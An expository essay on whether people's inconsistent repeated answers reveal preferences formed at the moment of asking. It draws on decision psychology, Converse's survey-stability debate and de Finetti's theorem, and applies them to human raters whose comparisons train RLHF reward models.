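# Whether inconsistent repeated answers reveal preferences constructed at the moment of asking

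## What it means to say a preference is constructed

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind at the time. Psychologists use the idea to explain why people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose a rater, a person who compares or scores the outputs of an AI system, reads two answers to a medical question on Monday and says that answer A is better than answer B. On Thursday she sees the same pair and says that B is better. She may have preferred one of them all along and made a mistake on one of the two days, or she may have had no preference between them before Monday and formed one each time she was asked.

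The second explanation depends on inferring from her differing answers that she had no preference to report. That inference is not valid as it stands, because other causes could have produced the same two records. She may have misread A or clicked the wrong button. She may have changed her mind on Wednesday after reading something about the drug in question. Or she may think A and B are about equally good, which is itself an opinion about them, and pick more or less at random because the form requires a choice. Whether anything could justify the inference depends on what "preference" and "constructed" mean, and researchers have used "constructed" in more than one way.

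The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person rates one thing above another. Strict preference is asymmetric, so a person who prefers A to B does not at that moment prefer B to A. If a rater picks A the first time and B the second, her answers cannot both correctly report one unchanging preference. Indifference is a separate relation, in which a person judges two things equal in value. The stable-preference-plus-noise account holds that a person has a fixed preference and that her answers vary because of noise, which is random error arising between the preference and the answer. Retest agreement is the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way both times. A rater who repeats herself on 80 pairs out of 100 has a retest agreement of 80 per cent, and one who tossed a coin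 for every pair would reach about 50. Retest agreement does not show why the answers match or differ.

### Three umpires

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) used a baseball joke, which the psychologist Paul Slovic quotes in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), to distinguish three views of values. Three umpires describe how they call pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the first view, values exist in a person as body temperature does, and people read and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly form their values as they are asked about them.

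The rater's reversal is hard to explain on the second view. If she knew her preference the way she knows that seven eights are fifty-six, she would give the same answer on both days unless she had changed her mind in between. The first view can explain the reversal as measurement error, like the variation in a thermometer's readings. The third can explain it too, because the preference she constructs on Monday may differ from the one she constructs on Thursday. A single reversal therefore cannot decide between the first and third views. Tversky and Thaler favored the third on the strength of other evidence.

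In the joke, the pitch crosses the plate before the third umpire makes his call. His ruling makes it a strike, but the path of the ball limits what he can reasonably rule. People who construct a preference may likewise have something firm to construct it from, and how much they have matters a good deal.

### Slovic's argument from procedure invariance

Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than merely revealing them. He contrasts this with the classical assumption that a decision maker has a complete ranking of all options and takes the highest one available. In his account, a person uses shortcuts instead of consulting a "master list". She may start from a prominent number and adjust it, rely on the most important attribute, ignore whatever the options share, or bring in a new attribute to decide between them. Her choice of shortcut, and therefore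 her preference, depends on time pressure, the wording and the kind of response she has to give.

His main reason is the failure of procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. He explains it with an analogy to weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. The same object comes out heavier either way, which is part of why nobody doubts that the objects had weights before they were measured. Asking a person to choose between two options is like using the pan balance, and asking her to rate or price each one is like using the sliding scale. With preferences, the two methods often give different orders. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes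 of Preference Reversal*, traced this pattern mainly to a failure of procedure invariance.

This is better evidence for the third umpire's view than the rater's change of answer, because the answers change with the method, and random error alone would not obviously cause that. But it does not quite show that no preference existed. The first umpire allowed for bias as well as error, and two thermometers can consistently differ by two degrees even though the patient has a definite temperature.

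The thermometer defence works only if someone can say which instrument is wrong, and Slovic doesn't treat any method of measuring preferences as more accurate than the others. When he writes that people "overprice" a gamble, he means that they would take the stated price over the gamble if offered both. He adds that the label does not make choice the "true" preference and pricing the biased one. If no method has a better claim than another, and they produce different orders, it is hard to say what the underlying order is. This is an argument to the best explanation, and Slovic limits his conclusion accordingly. He says that people "often" construct preferences, and he is referring to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so a lifelong tea drinker who turns down coffee is not a counterexample.

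One objection is that questions an experimenter treats as equivalent may not be equivalent to the person answering them. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, by McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, points out that tests of coherent choice usually assume that the context of a choice carries no relevant information. If a person learns something relevant from how a question is asked, she may be reasonable in answering differently when it is asked another way. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people must construct preferences at least some of the time, but they deny that this is in itself a failure of rationality, and ask whether people construct them reasonably. Their objection has less force against retest evidence, where the wording and the options stay the same.

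### Calculated when asked, or absent before

Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) observe in *Values and Preferences* that researchers who ask when people construct preferences may be asking different things. "Constructed" can mean that a preference changes across contexts. They argue that every preference is constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. Preferences follow goals, for instance, and goals shift with circumstances. This sense is too weak to support the inference that a rater who answers inconsistently constructed the preference when asked. A man who wants soup in January and ice cream in July has preferences that vary with context, but he could have reported both in March.

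"Constructed" can also mean that a person calculates the preference while judging or choosing. Warren and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, which depends on the person's goals, cognitive limits and experience. In *Constructing Preferences*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) shows how extensive the calculation can be. A person has to identify the alternatives and their properties, weigh the considerations for and against each, and work out what each would lead to and how likely that is. A rater comparing two new AI outputs has to do some of this work, because she cannot have a stored opinion of text that has just been generated. If "constructed" meant only "calculated", the claim that raters construct their preferences would be true but uninformative.

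But a person's values can already determine a preference that she works out only when asked. Suppose a second rater cares most about whether a medical answer gets the dose right, and only answer B does. She has never seen either answer, so she has to work out on Monday that she prefers B. When she works it out again on Thursday, she reaches the same preference because it follows from the same values. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describe people as constructing specific preferences from more basic values. Where those basic values are firm and clearly apply, the constructed preferences can be just as steady.

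*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1979 experiment in which people constructed answers from firm values that did not extend to dollar amounts. Respondents judged how serious a loss to society one death from each of 34 causes would be, by saying how many times greater or smaller it was than a standard loss of money. The standard was a million dollars for one group and ten thousand for the other. Presumably nobody arrived with such multipliers in mind, yet the two groups' average multipliers correlated at .94 across the causes, with smoking and alcohol at the low end and pesticides and nuclear accidents at the high end. For a death from alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, which imply losses of about $910,000 and $8,900.

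So people's sense of how the causes compared held steady, although they worked out the numbers on request. The dollar values differed about a hundredfold. A multiplier of 0.91 on the larger standard puts the death from alcohol at 910,000 dollars, and 0.89 on the smaller one puts it at 8,900. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, but they take the result to mean that people had reliable views about relative seriousness and no dollar figure in their heads. They concluded that designers of surveys on the money value of wetlands or clean air should see themselves as architects building a value rather than archaeologists uncovering one. The experiment compared the averages of two separate groups and nobody answered twice, so it is only indirect evidence that one person's comparisons are stable.

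The calculation can also happen before the question is asked. Failures of procedure invariance had popularized the idea that preferences are constructed on the spot. *Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) notes that, if this is so, choosing should take extra time because the chooser has to compare the options. In tests with starlings, how quickly the birds responded to an option predicted which one they would choose, and the paper concludes that they did not construct the preference at the time of choice. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, which discusses such starling studies, describes these preferences as latent, meaning that they exist before the animal has faced any choice. It is doubtful how far this applies to raters, because on the latent account the animal values each option as it meets it, usually one at a time, whereas a rater typically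 first sees both outputs in the comparison itself.

The inference about the Monday and Thursday rater needs a stricter sense than "calculated": before anyone asked, nothing about her settled which answer she would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a vocabulary for this. A gap in someone's preferences is uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to fill it, in which case reflection or inference can discover the preference behind the gap. It is multiply resolvable if she could fill it in several ways, and then the outcome is genuinely undetermined. (Some gaps are irresolvable, as when a person cannot say whether the death of a friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances.)

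The gap in the preferences of the rater who cares about doses can be filled in only one way. But suppose the rater who changed her answer likes both warmth and brevity, has never decided how much of one she would give up for the other, and faces a long, warm answer A and a short, curt answer B. If warmth is on her mind on Monday and brevity on Thursday, she will choose A and then B, and neither choice misreports her preference, because she had none to report.

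Even so, her answers are useful because they show which considerations she weighs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish constructed preferences like hers from non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In their scheme, a constructed preference carries a partial signal about a person's values and a non-attitude carries none, though they concede that the two overlap heavily in practice.

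### How raters' comparisons train a reward model

AI developers use raters' preferences to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores any output. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output to the other. If d is output A's score minus output B's, the probability that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. Developers then train a second model, the one people will use, to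 produce outputs that score well. AI systems now supply some of the comparisons, and according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, the balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference about the outputs, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one output is clearly better, but much less safe for value-laden or unfamiliar judgments. The way developers record comparisons makes it hard to check whether each rater has a preference. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters using it cannot declare a tie. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a binary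 training signal, with one output chosen and the other rejected.

*Knowing What You Want* (1980, reprinted 1988) called it an article of faith among researchers that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can draw out. It warned that when people do not know what they want, questioning can add random error, push answers towards whatever the questions suggest is correct, or make opinions look clearer and more extreme than they are. A forced choice between two outputs has this last effect by design. The rater torn between warmth and brevity leaves the same kind of record as the one who wanted the right dose, or one who clicked at random to get to the next pair. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a close call by giving two outputs nearly equal scores, but it has no separate value for a rater who had no view.

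## What each account predicts about repeated answers

Turning each explanation of the rater's Monday and Thursday answers into a probability model makes the explanations easier to compare, because each model gives a definite figure for her retest agreement. Several quite different models give the same figure.

### A fixed preference with error added

The stable-preference-plus-noise account assumes that a person has a fixed value for output A and another for output B. Suppose A's is higher. Each time she chooses, a random error adds to or subtracts from the gap between the values, and she chooses A unless the error is large enough to reverse the gap. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with errors that follow the normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve and gives very similar results. In both, a fixed gap and a fixed spread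 of errors produce a fixed probability p that she chooses A. A p of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.39 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

If her errors on Monday and Thursday are independent, she chooses A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)². Her retest agreement is the sum, p² + (1 − p)², which is 50 per cent when p is 0.5, 68 per cent when p is 0.8 and 82 per cent when p is 0.9. So a rater who reports her preference correctly nine times out of ten will contradict herself on almost one repeated question in five, because an error on only one of the two days makes her answers differ. If she remembers Monday's answer on Thursday and repeats it, her agreement rises although her judgment is no more accurate.

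Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, put reward models in this framework. They assume that each response has an unobserved reward measuring its quality, and they treat raters' choices as noisy evidence about that reward. They also point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices. Nor do comparisons reveal the size of the error. In Thurstone's model, doubling both the gap and the error leaves p unchanged, so a p of 0.8 could come from a rater who sees a large difference and answers carelessly, or from one who sees a small difference and answers very carefully.

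The formula also doesn't specify what the error is. In Thurstone's model, looking at A produces a momentary value that varies around a fixed average. The variation could be mistakes in reporting a steady liking, or real changes in how much she likes A. The equation is the same in both cases, but the second interpretation partly agrees with the view that she forms her preference when asked.

### An answer built from what comes to mind

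A simple model of construction replaces the fixed gap with a pool of considerations. The rater can think of many things that bear on the choice, such as that A is warmer, B is shorter, or A hedges too much. Each time she answers, she recalls three of them and chooses the output that at least two favor. On Thursday she may recall a different three. If a share q of the pool favors A, she chooses A with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is the chance that all three favor A plus the chance that exactly two do.

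Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* offers a fuller version, called preferences-as-memory. In their view, people assemble a preference from what they remember, rather than building it from nothing or retrieving a finished one. To decide about a CD, a person asks herself a series of questions and answers them from memory, usually without noticing. She might first look for what she likes about it and then for what she dislikes. The task influences the order. Someone choosing one of three CDs starts with the good points, while someone rejecting one of the three starts with the bad points. A homeowner naming a selling price thinks first of the house's attractions, while a buyer may think first of its drawbacks.

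The order matters because recalling one thing makes it harder, for a short while, to recall its competitors. Weber and Johnson give the example of a person who has just moved house and is about to remember her new phone number when a clerk reads out the old one, and she can no longer recall the new one. They apply the same idea to experiments from the 1980s in which Hoch asked people to list reasons for and against buying a product. People gave more reasons in whichever list they made first. Those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy, even though everyone made both lists. When Hoch put a delay between the listing and the prediction, the first list lost its advantage and the second had more influence.

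Researchers call this explanation query theory. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) tested it on impatience in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*. People tend to be more impatient when deciding whether to put off a reward than when deciding whether to bring one forward, even when the dates and amounts are the same. Participants listed reasons for having the thing now and reasons for having it later. The usual difference in impatience appeared when they followed the order people adopt spontaneously in each kind of decision, and disappeared when they followed the reverse order. Because the experimenters controlled the order, this is evidence that the order affects the decision.

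Under query theory, preferences constructed at the moment of asking can still produce consistent answers if the wording and setting stay the same. Repeating a question word for word will tend to prompt the same internal questions in the same order, and a rater may give the same answer twice for that reason alone. A change of setting can alter what comes to mind. Weber and Johnson cite a field experiment in which a supermarket played French and German music on alternate days. French wine sold better on the French days and German wine on the German days, and most of the shoppers questioned denied that the music had influenced them.

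### Three explanations of 68 per cent

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed a third model to explain why American voters gave unstable answers when interviewed three times over four years. He supposed that on a given issue some people hold a fixed opinion and give it every time, while everyone else has no opinion and answers as if tossing a coin. These random answers are called non-attitudes. If a share f of people have fixed answers, retest agreement is f + (1 − f)/2, because half of the people who answer randomly match their earlier answer by chance.

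In one retest, people who rate AI outputs gave the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Each of the three models can account for a hypothetical group of raters with that rate of agreement who all compare the same pair of outputs, half leaning towards A and half towards B.

- In the noise model, every rater has a preferred output and chooses it with probability 0.8. She picks it twice 64 per cent of the time and picks the other one twice 4 per cent of the time.
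- In Converse's mixture, 36 per cent of the raters have fixed answers and 64 per cent toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers match by luck, which adds 32 points to the 36.
- In the sampling model, about 71 per cent of the considerations in each rater's pool favor her side. Of the three she recalls, all favor it 36 per cent of the time and exactly two favor it 44 per cent of the time, so she again chooses that side with probability 0.8.

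Everyone in the first group has a preference, but nearly two thirds of the second group have none. Even a hundred rounds of questions could not distinguish the noise model from the sampling model, because in both a rater takes her usual side with probability 0.8 on every occasion, whatever she answered before. The mixture model predicts different patterns from these two, but only from the fourth round.

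| Pattern of answers | Noise and sampling models | Converse's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both of two rounds | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Same answer in all of three rounds | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Same answer in all of four rounds | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Three answers one way and one the other | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Two answers each way | 15.4% | 24.0% |

The match at three rounds follows from how three answers pair up. They form three pairs, and when there are only two options, either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If s is the share of raters who give the same answer in all three rounds, the average share of matching pairs is s + (1 − s)/3. If agreement between any two rounds is 68 per cent, that average is 0.68 and s is 0.52, whatever process produced the answers.

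Over four rounds, the accounts' predictions for the share of raters who give the same answer every time differ by only three percentage points, and a researcher would need more than a thousand raters to detect that reliably. The raters who give one answer three times and the other once are more informative. A person who takes her usual side 80 per cent of the time will fairly often depart from it once in four rounds, whereas a person who answers at random, as if tossing a coin, is more likely than she is to split two and two. A couple of hundred raters would be enough to detect this difference.

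*An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill, 2001) analyzed four rounds of answers from Swiss citizens, who were asked over nearly two years whether they supported measures to reduce pollution. Hill added a third group to Converse's two, made up of people who change their opinions for good reasons. The people who gave unstable answers did not seem to be answering at random. Hill thought John Zaller's notion of ambivalence, in which a person holds considerations on both sides of an issue, described them better. Ambivalence is much closer to the sampling model. The results also counted against the idea that poor survey questions cause most of the instability. The study covered only one issue in one country, and most people have at least something to draw on when asked about pollution.

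Even answers that fitted Converse's mixture perfectly would not refute the noise account, because under that account the gap can differ between raters. Suppose that 36 per cent of raters have a gap so wide that no error ever outweighs it, and the other 64 per cent have a gap of zero. The noise account then makes the same predictions as the mixture in every round. A rater with a gap of zero judges the two outputs equal on the noise account and has no opinion about them on Converse's, but on both accounts each of her answers is a coin toss.

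### De Finetti's theorem

This kind of rescue is available very widely, and a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 explains why. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, sets it out for endless series of outcomes with two possible values. Such a series is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes never changes their probability, so that AAB, ABA and BAA are all equally likely. De Finetti proved that every exchangeable series of this kind is a mixture of independent ones. In other words, there is a distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular series of n answers with k choices of A has the probability

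∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p).

*Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) explains that the result is equivalent to drawing a coin's weight from some distribution and then flipping that coin repeatedly. Here each rater is a coin. In the noise and sampling models for the 68 per cent group, half the coins land on A 80 per cent of the time and the other half do so 20 per cent of the time. In Converse's mixture, 18 per cent of the coins always land on A, 18 per cent always land on B and the rest are fair. So whenever the order of a rater's answers carries no information, an observer can treat them as draws from a fixed personal probability. The order does carry information if, for example, the rater is gradually shifting towards B, because later answers will then differ from earlier ones.

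The theorem strictly requires an infinite series of answers, and raters answer a question only a few times. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives a counterexample from Persi Diaconis in which two outcomes always differ. A rater would behave this way if she chose A or B at random on Monday and deliberately switched on Thursday. AB and BA are equally likely, so her pair of answers is exchangeable, but no personal probability p of choosing A could produce it, because every value of p gives a retest agreement of at least 50 per cent and hers is zero.

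Exceptions like this shrink if the answers come from a longer exchangeable series. Diaconis and David Freedman showed that for k answers from a series of n, some mixture of coins matches the probability of every pattern to within k(k − 1)/(2n). For four answers out of a thousand, that is 0.6 of a percentage point.

A rater's personal probability of choosing A, p, need not reflect a preference. Suppose she always clicks the left-hand output, and the software places A on the left at random four times in five. Her p is 0.8 and her retest agreement is 68 per cent, even if she has read neither output.

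A harder case is a rater whose answers create her preference. Her answers can be modelled with a bag that holds one ball marked A and one marked B. To answer, she draws a ball, says what is on it, and puts it back with another ball of the same letter. Her first answer is pure chance, but it makes the same answer more likely next time, and after many rounds she settles into a steady tendency. Her second answer matches her first with probability 2/3, which happens to be close to 68 per cent. This scheme is called Pólya's urn. Its draws are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the answers doesn't affect their probability, so AAB, ABA and BAA each have a probability of 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, her answers follow the same pattern as those of a rater who had a fixed probability p of answering A from the start, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Nobody could therefore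 tell from a record of answers whether the first one reported a leaning or created it.

### Preferences and mistakes in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even an observer who knows how a person behaves in every situation could not work out what she prefers without further assumptions. They split the explanation of her behaviour into a reward function, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

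A person's behaviour doesn't determine her reward function, because any reward function fits everything she does if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. A rater who chooses A 80 per cent of the time might prefer A and make a mistake one time in five, prefer B and make a mistake four times in five, or have no preference and a habit that happens to produce those proportions.

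Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. The simplest explanations include a person who values nothing and behaves as she does anyway, a person who values exactly what she does and never errs, and a person who values the opposite and fails every time. An explanation that most people would find reasonable has to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts her valuations and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every reasonable explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with her values reversed and her planner reversed to match.

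Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that reasonable explanations are longer is less secure than the short proof. The argument is mostly qualitative, and they acknowledge that program length depends on the choice of programming language. The proof depends on neither point. Asking the person what she meant does not settle which explanation is right, because "I meant to click A" is one more piece of behaviour to explain. They also note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

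People constantly judge one another's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. The noise model includes one, that errors are random and a person chooses what she prefers more often than not. This is plausible for misclicks but less so for systematic errors, because an observer who relies on it will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

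### Observations that could separate the accounts

Researchers can learn more if they do more than repeat the same question, provided that they are open about the assumptions they add. For example, they can introduce a cue that should make no difference, such as a random number or a piece of music, and assume that it does not change what a person values. If her errors are purely random, the cue should not change her probability of choosing A. In the sampling model it can, because it can change which considerations she recalls. If the share of recalled considerations that favor A rose from 71 to 80 per cent, her probability of choosing A would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

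A defender of the noise account can respond by adding a bias to the error, so that the cue distorts a rater's report but not her preference. Larger shifts among undecided people don't rule this out. A constant push of half a point toward A on the Bradley–Terry scale raises the chance of choosing A from 50 to 62 per cent for a rater who was evenly balanced, but only from 95 to 97 per cent for one who already strongly favored A. A shift that persists in a rater's later choices, after the cue is gone, is harder to explain as a distorted report.

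A second approach is to test whether the first answer affects later ones. Pólya's urn shows why observing a series of answers isn't enough, so an experimenter has to alter the first answer, perhaps with a cue or by leading a rater who chose A to believe that she chose B. If her answers only report a fixed preference, changing one should not affect the next. Weber and Johnson expect an effect, because recalling something changes the memory of it. They cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. But the question may have prompted some buyers to act on a wish they already had, so the result doesn't show that they had no preference beforehand.

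Both accounts predict that retest agreement should rise with experience. On the construction account, a rater who has judged hundreds of medical answers may have worked out what she cares about, while on the noise account, practice reduces error. The accounts differ on whether groups that start out with different answers will converge. Suppose that early cues push one group of raters towards long answers and another towards short ones, and that both groups then gain plenty of experience without the cues. If the two groups had similar fixed preferences, they should converge as the errors and biases wear off. If their early answers helped to form their preferences, each group could become consistent and still differ from the other.

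Finally, researchers can check whether answers predict what people do later. Suppose each rater goes on to use one of the two outputs, taking the one she prefers or picking at random if she has no preference. In the noise model, 98 per cent of the raters who gave the same answer three times will use the output they chose. In Converse's mixture, 31 per cent of these raters have no preference and were consistent by luck, so the figure is 85 per cent. Later conduct can therefore distinguish these two models after three rounds, which the answers alone cannot do. It is less useful for distinguishing the noise model from the sampling model, because a rater who thinks the matter over before acting may well choose the output that most of her considerations favor.

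Raters' later satisfaction with the outputs is a related check. Weber and Johnson treat a preference as a prediction of how a person will experience an outcome, and that prediction can be wrong. If raters are no happier with the output they chose than with the one they rejected, their choices predicted their satisfaction poorly. Greater satisfaction with the chosen output is harder to interpret, because choosing it may have made raters like it more.

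## Studies that ask people the same question again

Converse based his coin-tossing model on interviews with American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers asked the same people the same questions about policies such as foreign aid, school desegregation and federal housing. On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse also correlated the 1958 answers with the 1960 ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones. The correlations were between about 0.3 and 0.5 for the policy questions and above 0.7 for party loyalty. Most people evidently had steady party loyalties, but usually not steady opinions on policy.

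### One set of correlations, two readings

The correlations were no lower over four years than over two. If voters had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer gap. Converse thought only two explanations would fit. Some people might be deliberately switching sides at every interview, which he dismissed as absurd, or the public might consist of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. He tested the second explanation on the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, because the question was abstract and little had happened to change anyone's mind. The explanation fitted the answers from three interviews almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than one voter in five held a real opinion. It fitted other issues less well, which he attributed to a small group who had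 genuinely changed their minds.

A fixed preference reported with error also produces flat correlations, because the errors are no larger after four years than after two. A good fit over three interviews does little to exclude this explanation, since it and Converse's model make the same predictions for three rounds when the public is evenly divided. Their predictions differ when most people favor one side. If 70 per cent of people favor one side and everyone reports correctly 80 per cent of the time, the fixed-preference model predicts that 62 per cent of those who have switched will choose the majority side next time, whereas Converse's model predicts an even split. Even then, a defender of the noise account can again suppose that some people's preferences are stronger than others'.

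Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error came from vague wording and vague response categories, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and concluded that this vagueness caused nearly all of the inconsistency. To take a simplified example of correcting for error, suppose the correlation between answers is 0.4 for every pair of interviews. Because it does not fall with time, the analyst infers that real opinions did not drift, attributes the whole gap between 0.4 and 1 to error, and estimates that the correlation between people's true opinions is 1. But Converse's mixture also produces a correlation that does not fall with time, so the same correction would find perfectly stable opinions even if most people answered at random.

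Converse answered the charge of bad wording by pointing to people who had brought up an issue without prompting earlier in the interview. Their answers on that issue were nearly as steady as party loyalty. Since everyone was asked the same questions, he argued that reliability could not depend on the question alone. This is true, but people who follow an issue will also find a vague question about it easier to interpret, as Achen's account would predict.

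Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested whether question wording makes answers inconsistent. They took four questions from a long-running American election survey and compared each with a version rewritten to current standards, for example with labels on the response scale or with one short question in place of two. With the new wording, people contradicted themselves slightly more often on two questions and somewhat less often on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Vague wording that survey designers know how to fix does not seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers.

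### Considerations on both sides

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both readings. Estimates agreed that measurement error made up half or more of the variation in typical answers, but nobody had explained what the error consisted of. Zaller and Feldman called "measurement error" little more than another name for "unexplained variance". They also disagreed with Converse, arguing that most people who change their answers do have thoughts about the issue. Their theory adds to the sampling model the claim that recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind than old ones.

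They tested it on 457 Americans interviewed in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions concerned government job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans. Immediately after answering, some people explained what had gone through their minds. Others discussed the main phrases in the question before they answered. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more spending on services because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher expressed no doubt in either interview.

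Among people who explained their answers after giving them, those whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly balanced repeated their answers 50 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks all favored one side did so 87 to 96 per cent of the time. The sampling model predicts this pattern, but only seven to eleven people per issue made balanced remarks. Because the remarks followed the answers, they may also have been afterthoughts. A person who supports job guarantees in May and opposes them in June will usually defend each answer, and so will appear to have had mixed considerations either way. People who talked before answering provide a better test, and the difference was smaller among them. Those with balanced remarks repeated their answers 54 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 88 per cent for those with one-sided remarks. Zaller and Feldman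 attribute much of the weakness of this result to errors in classifying the remarks. They also found that the balance of remarks within a single interview barely predicted who would switch.

Another of their predictions failed. An average of many considerations should vary less than an average of one or two, so people who talked the issue through before answering should have given steadier answers than people who explained themselves afterwards. Instead, their two answers were less closely correlated in eight of nine comparisons. But the comparison was unfair, because only the people who explained themselves afterwards were explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the question. Among the least politically aware, 38 per cent of that group gave no opinion, against 4 per cent of the other group. This probably removed many of the people who would have switched from the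 group that explained afterwards.

In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder sided with Achen. They averaged each person's answers to many questions within a broad area of policy so that random errors would cancel, and the averages were much more stable over time than single answers. They concluded that stable policy opinions are widespread, at least across broad areas.

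Averaging has the same effect if only a person's pool of considerations is stable. Zaller and Feldman imagine one person whose pool is 80 per cent liberal and another whose pool is 20 per cent liberal, each answering from whichever single consideration comes to mind. In a population split evenly between these two types, the variance between people is 0.09 and the variance within each person's answers is 0.16. Single answers from two interviews then correlate at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.36, which is within Converse's range. Averaging each person's answers to ten questions that draw on the same pool cuts the variance within each person to 0.016 and raises the correlation to 0.85, even though nobody in this population had an opinion on any of the questions before hearing it.

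Converse's mixture can produce the same two correlations if 36 per cent of people, evenly divided between left and right, hold firm views on all ten questions and everyone else answers each one as if tossing a coin. His own data make that unlikely, because people with real opinions on one issue often had none on another. Averages over many questions are good evidence that something about voters lasts, but they do not show that it is an opinion on the questions asked.

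### Repeats a few minutes apart

Retests after months or years leave time for real changes of mind. Jenke and King avoided this by asking the same question twice in one sitting, with several similar questions in between. Respondents typically chose between two imaginary election candidates, each described by a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of people switched their answer. They had received no new information and do not seem to have noticed the repetition. In earlier research with the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. Jenke and King also calculated bounds on this switching rate for a 1948 survey that had asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. The midpoint was 22 per cent.

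Haste accounts for part of the switching. When the experimenters allowed only two seconds per question, people switched about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. With six seconds, the rate fell to 26 per cent. Among people who could take as long as they liked, it levelled off at about 22 per cent after ten seconds. Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining switching to randomness in how the brain works, which no improvement in a survey could remove. They class this as noise around a real preference, but acknowledge that lasting dispositions and judgments formed when needed would look the same in such data.

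They tried to test Zaller and Feldman's theory by showing some respondents the same prompt before both askings, such as one suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. If people switch because different considerations come to mind, an identical prompt should make their answers more consistent, but it made almost no difference. This is a weak test, because a prompt can make some people more consistent and others less so. In the sampling model's evenly divided group, retest agreement is 68 per cent. A prompt that raises the share of considerations favoring A by nine points in everyone's pool lifts agreement to 81 per cent among people who lean towards A. Among people who lean towards B, agreement falls to 56 per cent, because their pools are now more evenly balanced. Overall agreement rises by only about one point.

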